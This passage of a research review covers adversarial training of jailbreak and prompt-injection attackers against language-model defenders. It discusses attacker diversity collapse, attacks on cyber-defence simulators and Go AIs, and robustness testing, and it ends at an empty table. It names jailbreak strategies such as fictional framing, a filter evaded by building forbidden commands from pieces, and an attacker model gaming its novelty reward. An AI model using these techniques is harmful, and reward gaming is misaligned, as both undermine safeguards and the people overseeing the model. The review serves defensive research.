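Training against the frozen attacker led to a lower ASR but many more refusals of harmless requests. On WildJailbreak, the average of the rates at which the defender resisted harmful prompts and answered harmless ones was 89.5% for Qwen with the frozen attacker and 88.5% with the learning one. For Llama, the averages were 82.6% and 83.8%. The learning attacker therefore mostly changed the balance between safety and helpfulness on this benchmark. On XSTest, however, it raised Qwen's average, calculated the same way, from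 87.1% to 90.3%. It also preserved the quality of ordinary answers.

The two papers also mean different things by a frozen attacker. AdvGame's frozen attacker had never learned to attack well, so there was more to gain from training it to disguise harmful requests. MAGIC's could already disguise them in 20 ways. It also rewrote harmless requests, but it couldn't adapt when the defender refused too much. An attacker that keeps learning can adapt, because it earns a reward whenever the defender refuses a harmless request. This would explain why letting the attacker learn reduced ASR in AdvGame and over-refusal in MAGIC.

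In both cases, though, much of the benefit came from having an attacker at all. When Wen and colleagues trained the Qwen defender on plain requests with no attacker, it answered only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests that resemble harmful ones. Training against a frozen attacker raised this to 91.6%, and letting the attacker learn added another five points. A developer with limited computing power could reasonably start with a strong frozen attacker that rewrites both harmful and harmless requests, then check whether a learning attacker lowers ASR without reducing compliance with harmless requests.

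## Why the attacks lose variety

An attacker in training usually earns reward for attacks that work and nothing extra for new kinds of attack. It therefore tends to settle on a few kinds, and the defender gets little practice against any others.

### How rewarding success narrows the attacks

Suppose an attacker can disguise a harmful request in three ways: as fiction, as an order from some authority, or as a translation exercise. Against the current defender, these work 50%, 40% and 30% of the time. The attacker starts by using each equally often. Each round of training multiplies a trick's share $p_i$ by its success rate $s_i$ and rescales the shares to add up to 1:

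$$p_i' = \frac{p_i s_i}{\sum_j p_j s_j}$$

Real updates are messier but push in the same direction. All figures are percentages:

| Rounds of training | Fiction | Authority | Translation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 46.6 |
| 10 | 89.8 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 48.9 |

The attacker's success rate has risen by only nine percentage points, and it has almost stopped using two of its three tricks. Translation still works 30% of the time, but a group of 16 attacks now has only about an 8% chance of including a translation attack, so training rarely reinforces it. If the defender then trains on 1,000 successful attacks, about 918 of them will use fiction and 3 will use translation.

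A defender that learns can interrupt this loss of variety. If it cuts the success rate of fiction attacks to 5%, the attacker's next mix is 53% fiction and 45% authority, which is more varied than before. One round later, authority makes up 85% of the mix. The variety of a co-trained attacker's attacks therefore depends partly on how quickly the defender learns to block the most common one.

### Measuring variety

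The most common measure of variety uses text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The further apart the attacks' embeddings are, the more varied the attacks should be. But *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that embeddings mostly reflect the topic. With one embedding model, prompts that shared both a harmful request and a strategy had an average similarity of 0.72, where 1 is the maximum. Changing the strategy lowered this only to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. An attacker that uses one strategy on many topics can therefore look varied.

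Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, avoids this problem by comparing only attacks on the same request. If $d_b(u)$ is the average distance between attacks on request $b$ after $u$ updates, the share of the original variety that remains is

$$\text{diversity retention} = \frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

Attack length can still distort the result. Even before training, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 between short attacks and 0.20 to 0.21 between long ones, so an attacker that starts writing longer attacks will seem to lose variety.

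Researchers can also label each attack's strategy and count the strategies. To keep very rare strategies from counting as much as common ones, they can calculate an effective number of strategies, $2^H$, where $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. In the example above, this number falls from 3 to 1.4. The measure depends on the list of labels and can miss a loss of variety among attacks with the same label. In one of Tava's training runs, the mix of strategies became more even while the attacks within each strategy became more alike.

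Researchers can also test whether attacks that beat one defender beat others. As with GPT-Red, attacks that don't transfer may be tailored to the first defender or too weak to beat others. Attacks that beat every defender could be varied or all exploit one weakness that the defenders share.

### Variety lost during co-training

Tava published two studies of this narrowing in November 2026. In the first, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker trained against Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Each round had two attacker updates and one defender update. Before each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and it was rewarded only for success.

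After 12 rounds, diversity retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attacker's first-try success rate against the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical framing, which presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

Some of the measured loss of variety came from longer attacks. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The runs also narrowed to different degrees. In one, 79% of successful attacks ended up using hypothetical framing. In another, 32% did, and three other strategies each accounted for more than 15%. All three runs included a learning defender, so this study couldn't show whether the defender was causing the narrowing or slowing it down.

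### Looking for the cause

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used the same models to compare three versions of training. One updated both agents, another froze the defender, and the third updated both but halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. The success rate here is the share of all attacks that beat the untrained defender.

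| | Both agents learn | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 attacker updates | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Success after 12 and 24 | 50%, 84% | 61%, 67% | 16%, 53% |

The attacker's attacks narrowed soonest against the frozen defender, so narrowing doesn't require the defender to adapt. A learning defender delayed the narrowing by about six updates but hardly reduced the eventual loss of variety.

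Large updates aren't necessary for the loss of variety either. With half the learning rate, the attacker still lost almost 30% of its variety, although no early update was large. It also learned more slowly, which accounts for much of its apparent advantage. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, its average retention was 0.75, compared with 0.93 when both agents learned at the normal rate. Two very large early updates may have given the frozen-defender version a head start.

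Tava also considered whether some attacks work better than others. In all three versions, an attack succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often if the most similar attack from the previous round had succeeded. This advantage was about the same just after a defender update as between updates. It could come from a weakness in the defender or a bias in the judge, and Tava didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones.

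The remaining main candidate is reward reinforcement, in which training makes successful attacks more common. This narrows the next batch only if the successful attacks are more alike than the attacks as a whole, as they were in all 72 attacker updates of the first study. In the version of the second study where both agents learned, more than 80% of the attacks began with the same four words by the end.

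These results fit the three-trick example well, but they are correlations. Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular attacks more likely, or try a different reward. Each version had only one run, and retention already differed by 0.16 between two versions that had identical settings for the first two updates. The early gap between the frozen and learning defenders is probably real, because retention was at least 0.70 after 12 updates in all four runs, across both studies, where the defender learned at the normal rate.

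### Two remedies that failed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to preserve variety by keeping the attacker's word choices less predictable. They measured this with token entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. One remedy added a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker usually sets up its strategy. The other rescaled the updates so that increases and decreases in entropy roughly balanced. They trained three attackers against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps, with these results:

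| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Average distance between attacks on one request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased variety a little but lowered the success rate by ten points, and increasing the bonus by half turned the attacks into nonsense. Balancing had almost no effect on variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that the attacker with no remedy almost always said it was writing a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it sometimes claimed to be making a documentary or a training course, but it still hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario. An attacker can raise its entropy without changing its strategy because there are many ways to word the same pretext.

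GPT-4.1 stayed fixed in this experiment, so the table shows that the remedies fail when only the attacker learns. They may perform differently in co-training.

### Does self-play keep the attacks varied?

Liu and colleagues report that self-play, in which one model plays both roles, prevents this collapse. They took about 250 attacks each from a self-play attacker and one trained alone against a fixed defender, and used GPT-4o to assign each attack to one of 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone wrapped the request in a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker's most common tactic accounted for only 29.8%. The effective number of tactics was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

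Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to co-evolution. But when they removed the hidden reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks of all by their text-similarity measures, so playing against a learning defender is not enough by itself to keep attacks varied. Their embedding comparison may also partly reflect topic. The attacker trained alone often turned unrelated requests into ones about disinformation campaigns, which would make its attacks look alike whatever tactics it used.

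These findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues compare self-play with training an attacker alone, whereas Tava's retention figures compare each attacker with the same model before training. After 12 updates, Tava's results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, since the attacker facing a learning defender had kept much more of its variety. The two differ on whether this advantage lasts.

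The strength of the defender may explain this. In self-play, the defender improved until most attacks failed, so the attacker had to keep finding new ones. Tava's defender got only about 12 small training steps per round, and 57% to 65% of attacks still beat it near the end, so the attacker had little incentive to move away from its most frequent attack. Liu and colleagues' attacker also had more ways to earn a reward, including getting the defender to refuse harmless requests. Repeating Tava's experiment with much more defender training per round would test whether the defender's strength matters.

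### A larger collection and a weaker defence

Zorz (2026) reported in the Help Net Security article *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt injections had left AI agents easier to hijack. The article is based on *PIPETTE*, in which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282.

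He and colleagues then trained a separate defender on each collection and tested it with three other attack methods on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B and with two kinds of defender training: reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to copy correct actions. They also built an attacker of their own, PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward for new strategies. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three methods:

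| Source of training attacks | Qwen, RL | Qwen, SFT | Llama, RL | Llama, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 11 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| PISmith | 19 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| PIPETTE-Red | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defender in three of four cases, but only the first difference is substantial, and the others are just one or two tasks. "Easier to hijack" here means easier than the defender trained on RL-Hammer's attacks. The comparison doesn't show that training made either agent worse. Zorz also notes that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model.

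He and colleagues suspect that PISmith mostly reused a few strategies on more tasks. To check, they used a language model to sort each collection of attacks into strategies and rate from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, PISmith's stayed flat or fell after early training, and PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60.

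RL-Hammer and PISmith both have safeguards against repetition, but these act on wording. RL-Hammer reports that its attacker model could earn the variety reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith uses an entropy bonus, which Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted with little success.

A large collection of attacks did no harm when the attacks were varied. PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection for each model and the strongest defender in all four cases. The collections also differ in how the attackers sampled their attacks, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. All the attackers trained against a frozen agent, so this is evidence about what a defender should train on, whether or not its opponent is learning.

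### Comparing the remedies

Novelty rewards have the best evidence. PIPETTE-Red's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \text{success} \times (1-E),$$

where success is 1 or 0 and $E$ is how well the strategies it has already found explain the new attack. A successful attack with $E = 0.9$ earns an extra 0.1, one with $E = 0.2$ earns 0.8, and a failed attack earns nothing however original it is.

CoFiBreak, an attacker for multi-turn jailbreaks, is also rewarded for novelty only when its attacks work well enough. The reward favours strategies that are rare among its current attacks on the same request. It also favours distance between embeddings after removing the part that identifies the request, so changing the topic isn't rewarded. Against three leading models, CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the strongest rival attackers. Song and colleagues measured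 only attacks, so their results don't show whether training a defender on those attacks would make it stronger.

Both systems keep a record of past attacks. Without one, an attacker could earn the novelty reward repeatedly by switching between two old tricks. A developer could also save whole past attackers, as policy-space response oracles do. Early versions of the attacker may be especially useful, because in two of the runs in Tava's first study the attacks became more varied before they narrowed, with retention peaking at 1.41 and 1.66. But saved attackers can't supply a trick that none of them used, and none of these studies tests how much saving them helps.

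Training against several defenders seemed to broaden GPT-Red's attacks. This should work only if the defenders have different weaknesses, because if fiction beats them all, training gives the attacker no incentive to try anything else. Bullwinkel and colleagues also suggest a varied pool of defenders but haven't tested one.

The most direct way to keep a strategy in use is to give it its own attacker. In the three-trick example, an attacker restricted to translation would keep using it no matter how well fiction worked. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that trains attackers this way. However, each added strategy requires another attacker, and the method covers only strategies that someone has thought to list. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a version, also untested, that needs only one attacker, which gets different instructions during training.

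They also suggest adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training, which could help even if the attacker's range of attacks stays narrow. Those jailbreaks could then no longer be used to test how the defender handles unfamiliar attacks.

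## Attackers and defenders in simulated computer networks

An attacker in a simulated computer network chooses from a short list of actions, whereas a language-model attacker can word its attacks in countless ways, even if it relies on only a few strategies. The simulator's designers set that list before training starts, which limits how varied the attacks can be. With so few actions, experiments need little compute and are easy to repeat, but a defender can learn to resist everything on the list and still be unprepared for a real intruder.

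### A typical simulated network

*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) uses a network from the second CAGE challenge, a competition for automated defenders. The network has 13 machines in three sections, and a server in the innermost section runs a critical service.

The attacker starts on an ordinary user's computer. It can search for other machines, look for vulnerable services on them, exploit one to get in, and gain higher privileges. With enough control of the critical server, it can disrupt that server's service. The defender constantly monitors connections. It can also inspect a machine's files, set up decoy services that raise an alert, remove malicious programs, or restore a machine to a safe state.

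Each side sees only part of what is happening. The attacker initially knows only about its starting machine and has to discover the rest. The defender knows which machines exist but has to infer which ones the attacker controls. Monitoring detects an ordinary exploit 95% of the time.

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) gives an example of typical rewards. The defender loses 2 points when a machine is compromised and 1 for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. Such numbers determine how cautious the defender becomes. Suppose an intruder would hold a machine for ten steps, and the defender would lose 2 points per step. By restoring the machine, the defender gives up 1.1 points, including the 0.1 it would have gained by doing nothing, and saves 20 if an intruder is there. Restoring is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance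 of an intruder exceeds 5.5%. If the penalty for restoring were 10 points, the threshold would be about 50%.

### Why the weights are usually separate

The attacker and the defender have different inputs and actions, so a shared network would have to handle both sets, with little benefit. A language model can use the same reading and writing skills in both roles, but these agents usually start with no skills to share. Their networks are also small. Potteiger and colleagues' attacker uses layers of 64 units, so giving the defender a separate network takes almost no extra memory.

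Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) give another reason for separation in *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*. In their simulation, only the attacker knows for certain which machines it has compromised. They train two independent networks and reject a common training method in which the critics see both sides' observations, because it would leak this information. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use a variant of that method in CyberMARL.

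### Joint training in CyberBattleSim

In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment in training an attacker and a defender together. They added a defender that could learn to CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator originally built to train attackers. The network had ten machines. The attacker earned points for its progress, and the defender's reward was the negative of the attacker's. The defender could wipe and reinstall machines, block traffic or stop services, but it had to keep 60% of the network available. If it failed, it lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

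This last rule ruined the first joint run. The untrained defender kept breaking it, and each time the attacker had to start again. By the time the defender had learned to keep the network running, the attacker was too far behind to catch up. By the end of training, it averaged a score of only 6, even on an undefended network, while an attacker that chose valid actions at random scored 61 in much shorter episodes. The defender's score of −6 looked excellent only because its opponent had learned almost nothing.

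Kunz and colleagues then kept the penalty but let the episode continue. The jointly trained attacker now scored 96 against its training partner and 310 with no defender.

They also tested defenders against an attacker that had trained alone on an undefended network, so neither defender had met it before:

| Defender | Attacker's average score, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| None | 320.6 ± 34.1 |
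| Trained against a random attacker | 127.1 ± 52.1 |
| Trained jointly with a learning attacker | 98.5 ± 22.6 |

Both trained defenders clearly helped. The jointly trained one had the better average, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Even a real difference might only show that a competent attacker is better practice than a random one, because Kunz and colleagues didn't test a defender trained against a strong frozen attacker.

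Kunz and colleagues also mention, without giving figures, early signs of over-specialization in later runs. A defender trained against an attacker that used one learning algorithm did well against that attacker but poorly against one that used a different algorithm.

### Settings that favour one side

Shahid and colleagues found that in the game with vulnerable ports described at the start, the defender quickly gained the advantage and kept it. With the default settings, the attacker's win rate stayed near zero. Without traps, the attacker succeeded more often, but the defender could still limit it by aggressively slowing traffic, though this harmed ordinary users more. Raising the number of requests needed for a break-in from 300 to 400 made the attacker less successful and slowed its learning, because it reached its main reward less often.

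These results are hard to reproduce from the paper because it describes the agents both as neural networks and as lookup tables. It also lists 20,000 training episodes in one place and discusses 50,000 in another.

Galinkin and colleagues found the opposite balance. They trained agents in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator that represents a network as a graph, and tested them on networks of 50 machines. There were two types of attacker, a ransomware group that needed to control 80% of the network and an advanced persistent threat (APT) that tried to get data from a single valuable machine.

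The defender's alerts caught 60% of malicious activity but also flagged 10% of harmless activity. If the attacker holds 2 of the 50 machines and the defender checks each machine once, the defender will raise an average of 1.2 correct alerts and 4.8 false ones, so four out of five alerts will be false.

Two of the defenders trained against both types of attacker. One used a single network, and the other had a manager network that periodically chose between two specialized policies. They won 17.3% and 17.6% of games respectively, averaged over both attackers, and did better overall than defenders trained against only one type. The highest win rate against ransomware was 31%, and no defender won more than 4.6% of games against the APT.

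Training against both types therefore seems to help, but "robust" is much too strong a word for the resulting defender, though the paper uses it. The test also used the same two types of attacker as the training, so it doesn't show how these two defenders would cope with a third type.

Shahid and colleagues' defender almost always won, while Galinkin and colleagues' defenders usually lost. The simulators differ so much in what the defender can see and what the attacker must do that these win rates are little help in judging which training method is better. They also can't be used to predict how often a defender would win on a real network.

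### Learning from stored attacks

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues connected the attacker and defender through a store of past attacks. They used traffic records from Locked Shields, an annual cyber-defence exercise in Estonia. The attacker altered the statistical features of malicious traffic so that the defender would classify it as harmless.

With an earlier method in which the attacker made only small changes, retraining the classifier once stopped most later attacks of the same kind. But real attackers can easily switch to quite different communication software, so their changes needn't be small. CyberMARL therefore lets both agents keep learning and allows larger changes.

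Only successful attacks go into the store. In the reported case, 10% of the defender's training examples came from the store and 40% were harmless. The rest were presumably ordinary malicious traffic. Because attacks are stored before the defender trains on them, an attack may have stopped working by then.

The attacker quickly learned to fool the defender reliably, but then its success suddenly collapsed. The defender recovered briefly before its own reward fell to about 0.4, where 1 would mean classifying everything correctly. A defender that labelled all traffic malicious would have scored 0.6 on the mixture above. Both agents ended up performing badly, even though the store was meant to prevent runaway feedback. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that the way they initialized the defender made training unstable, but they couldn't explain why the defender's reward settled at 0.4.

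A store of old examples can also help prevent forgetting, if the defender keeps training on them. Otherwise an attacker could use one kind of traffic until the defender forgot the others, and then switch to one of those. Keeping every example may be impractical on a busy network, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest keeping a small representative set.

### Attackers with new abilities

Defenders for the second CAGE challenge usually train against two scripted attackers. One heads straight for the critical server, and the other takes over each section of the network before moving on. Potteiger and colleagues tested two strong defenders: CardiffUni, which won the competition, and KEEP, a newer one designed to work on different network layouts. Neither scripted attacker ever disrupted the critical service when facing these defenders.

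Potteiger and colleagues then trained new attackers against the frozen defenders. In some versions, the attacker could also flood a machine with traffic, use a stealthier exploit that monitoring detected only 10% of the time, or do both. Finally, they retrained KEEP against the learned and scripted attackers. The figures show the share of time steps in which the learned attacker disrupted the critical service:

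| Attacker's actions | CardiffUni | KEEP | KEEP after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original actions | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| With flooding | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0 |
| With the stealthier exploit | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| With both | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0 |

The first row shows that CardiffUni had a serious weakness even against an attacker with no new abilities, which the scripted attackers had never exposed. This is good evidence for Hicks and colleagues' warning that fixed attackers can produce brittle defenders. They based that warning on a workshop of 25 specialists and on earlier studies in which learned policies performed badly after modest changes to their environment, not on an experiment of their own.

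A learning attacker can also miss a weakness if it is poorly trained. With CAGE's usual attacker reward and the original actions, the attacker disrupted the service in only 3% of time steps against CardiffUni. This rose to 65% when Potteiger and colleagues rewarded it for each stage of the attack, even without their method's other changes.

Kunz and colleagues had similar trouble with rewards. When they deducted a point for each impossible action, the attacker stopped trying to move between machines and scored zero. When impossible actions earned nothing, the attacker scored 359.

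For defenders, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* reports that sparse rewards, given only for a few important outcomes, make training more reliable and produce more effective agents, provided the rewards match the real goal and the defender encounters them often. This needn't conflict with the results for attackers. A defender usually starts with a clean network, which is the state that training should reward, while an attacker may have to complete a long series of steps before it receives any reward.

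Retraining worked well against the attackers KEEP was retrained on. Its average reward against the learned attacker with both new actions improved from −894 to −40, while its reward against the scripted attackers fell by only 2 to 10 points. But Potteiger and colleagues didn't train another attacker against the retrained defender. As in the two-channel game, blocking one attack may leave another open, so the near-zero figures don't show that KEEP is hard for a new attacker to beat.

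### Language models as attackers

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) used language models to attack network defenders that had been trained by reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a plan. A second model turns the plan into a program, which runs in the simulator. Reinforcement learning updates only the planner, and the researchers trained a separate planner against each defender.

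They tested four defenders from the fourth CAGE challenge and one from CyberWheel, another simulator. The table gives each defender's average reward, so lower figures mean more successful attacks:

| Defender | Scripted attacker | Conventional RL attacker | Trident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN (CAGE 4) | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| HMARL3 (CAGE 4) | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| HMARL4 (CAGE 4) | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
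| MARL (CAGE 4) | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |
| PPO (CyberWheel) | 4,575 | −66 | 36 |

Masukawa and colleagues summarize the CAGE 4 results as an average performance loss of 628%. This percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on how close each defender's original reward was to zero. HMARL3's loss of 717 points counts as 541%, while HMARL4's larger loss of 1,301 points counts as only 138%. Still, all four defenders did far worse against Trident than against the scripted attacker.

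Training the planner made a large difference. The same system with an untrained planner caused an average loss of 183% in CAGE 4. With GPT-4o as the planner, the loss was 49%, but Masukawa and colleagues had developed the instructions around the smaller model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show that a small trained planner would beat today's best models.

The conventional attacker, a small neural network that chooses one action at a time, did much less damage than Trident in CAGE 4 but slightly more in CyberWheel. Finding a serious weakness therefore does not always require a language model, and a developer could start with the cheaper conventional attacker.

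The defenders stayed frozen throughout, so Trident shows how badly they can fail but not whether co-training would make them stronger. Masukawa and colleagues suggest training defenders against these attackers as a next step.

### From the simulator to a real network

Some of the defenders above rely on information they would not have on a real network. Kunz and colleagues gave theirs a complete list of infected machines, which no monitoring tool can reliably provide. Hicks and colleagues call such inputs "magic" observations. In *NetForge RL*, Jankowski (2026) describes a more realistic simulator that gives defenders simulated security logs instead.

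Simulated actions also leave out much of the work that real ones involve. Restoring a machine may take a single step in a simulator, but on a real network it can take much longer, and the attacker can keep moving in the meantime. Many simulators make the agents take turns, and Hicks and colleagues warn that this can affect what the agents learn. Episodes usually end after a few hundred or thousand steps, whereas a real intruder may wait months before acting. Training on short episodes does little to teach a defender to look for such an intruder.

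Simulating ordinary users is another difficulty. If a simulator has no users, a defender can learn to block traffic freely because this disrupts nobody. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) contrasts Yawning Titan with PrimAITE, a more detailed simulator that includes background users. Scripted users help, but real behaviour changes. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained a classifier on Locked Shields traffic from 2018. It had a 99.6% chance of ranking a random malicious example from that year above a random harmless one. For examples from 2017, the chance was 97.1%. Both kinds of traffic seem to have changed between the exercises.

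A defender may also learn the layout of one network instead of how to defend networks in general. If the seventh number in its input always describes the main server, it can learn to protect whichever machine is listed seventh. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier work in which just reordering the machines or changing a few connections made defenders perform much worse. KEEP reduces this problem by treating the network as a graph, so a machine's connections matter more than its place in a list.

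Training on many networks should also help. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes defenders trained on randomly varied scenarios, with the attacker starting in different places. Jankowski's simulator generates new networks and keeps some scenarios for testing. But every network from a generator follows that generator's rules, and a real company's network may not.

*SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in security, identifies 11 recurring pitfalls, from modelling the problem to deploying the agent. Some researchers have nevertheless moved trained agents out of simulation. Kunz and colleagues describe an earlier test in which agents trained in the CybORG simulator used real security tools on three virtual machines connected in a line. About a third of the transfers failed. Hicks and colleagues report that a British defence programme had some success moving a defender from PrimAITE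 to a system of virtual machines and physical hardware, though this took considerable engineering work.

Training directly on realistic systems would avoid some of these problems, but it is slow. Kunz and colleagues cite a system running real attack tools that took several days to complete one training run on a fairly small network. A simplified version of Jankowski's simulator runs 250,000 steps per second. At that speed, the 2 million steps used to train the defenders in *The MAL Simulator* would take eight seconds, not counting the time spent updating the agents. As a practical compromise, most of the training can be done in a fast simulator, with regular checks of the results on real software. Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with a simple version and checking it against a realistic system before making it larger.

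## Testing the defence against attackers it has not met

Once retrained, the network defender KEEP almost completely stopped the attackers used in its retraining, but Potteiger and colleagues didn't then train a new attacker against it. Many claims of robustness lack the same test.

### What a claim of robustness needs

A claim that a defender is robust should state which attackers it covers, what they know, how much effort they can make, and how well the defender still does its ordinary work. For the email assistant described at the start, a complete claim might be that an attacker who can write one email, knows how the defence works and can test 1,000 drafts will succeed in at most 5% of tasks, while the assistant still completes at least 95% of harmless tasks. The claim needs to include the number of drafts because it might otherwise cover only a single careless attempt. It also needs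 the figure for harmless tasks, since an assistant that refused everything would meet the 5% limit.

In symbols, let $\mathcal{A}(K,B)$ be all the attackers with knowledge $K$ and budget $B$, $S(A,D)$ the success rate of attacker $A$ against defender $D$, and $C(D)$ the share of harmless tasks that the defender completes. The claim is then

$$\max_{A \in \mathcal{A}(K,B)} S(A,D) \le 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad C(D) \ge 0.95.$$

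Effort can also mean computing power. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) set three standards for programs that play the board game Go. A robust program shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of computing power. The program should also be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching further ahead before each move.

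### Three kinds of evidence

Developers often treat three quite different results as evidence of the same thing:

| Evidence | Attacker | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training result | The defender's own training partner | The defender learned to stop this opponent |
| Fixed benchmark | A list of attacks that doesn't change in response to the defender | The defender stops these attacks, and perhaps similar ones |
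| Fresh adaptive attack | A new attacker optimised against the finished defender | This method found few weaknesses within its budget |

If the attackers stay within the stated limits, none of these success rates can exceed the maximum in the formula, so each is only a lower bound on the worst case. A fresh adaptive attack usually gives the tightest bound, for the same reason that researchers use one to estimate exploitability.

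Testing the defence requires an attacker that the defender hasn't trained against and that can adapt to it. Benchmark attacks may be new to the defender, but they are fixed in advance. GPT-Red could adapt to GPT-5.6 but wasn't new to it, because GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

The difference also matters outside security. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. It reports that adversarial training cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a new attacker trained from scratch against the improved network found a different weak point.

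Benchmarks can also rank defences in the wrong order. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) compares two versions of a defence that revises itself after failures. One version revises only a written policy, and the other also revises a filter that blocks commands matching set patterns. The version with the filter did better against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against it 12.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the policy-only version. In one case, the attacker built a forbidden command from separate pieces, so it matched none of the filter's patterns. Similarly, AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench disappeared under one of the adaptive attacks that Paulus and colleagues ran.

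### Beating agents trained by self-play

Earlier work on games shows why a fresh attacker is necessary. In one game from *Adversarial Policies*, a simulated humanoid robot has to run past an opponent to reach a finish line. A normal opponent stopped the runner 47% of the time, and a trained attacker stopped it 86% of the time. The attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so the attack worked by changing what the runner observed.

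*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeated the experiment, and the same kind of attack won 71% of games. The attack failed in a wrestling game between four-legged robots, where it had also done poorly in the original study.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues then trained the runner against the attacker, whose win rate fell to about 10%. But a new attacker trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first, by lying on the ground where the runner would trip. The improved runner could also no longer play well against a normal opponent. Including games against the normal opponent in its training largely prevented this, although that opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

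### Superhuman Go programs

The robots weren't especially good at their games, so a lack of skill might explain their weaknesses. It doesn't explain the weaknesses of KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead.

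The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. But a new attacker, trained against the patched program, won all 1,048 of its games against KataGo without search. It still won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting its particular weaknesses rather than by being good at Go in general.

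The second attacker used about 110 times as much computing power as the first, and 14% as much as KataGo's own training. The patch may have made KataGo harder to attack, but some of the extra computing power went into training the second attacker to beat KataGo with search as well.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the resulting networks and tried two other defences. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently. New attackers beat all three defences:

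| Defence | New attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
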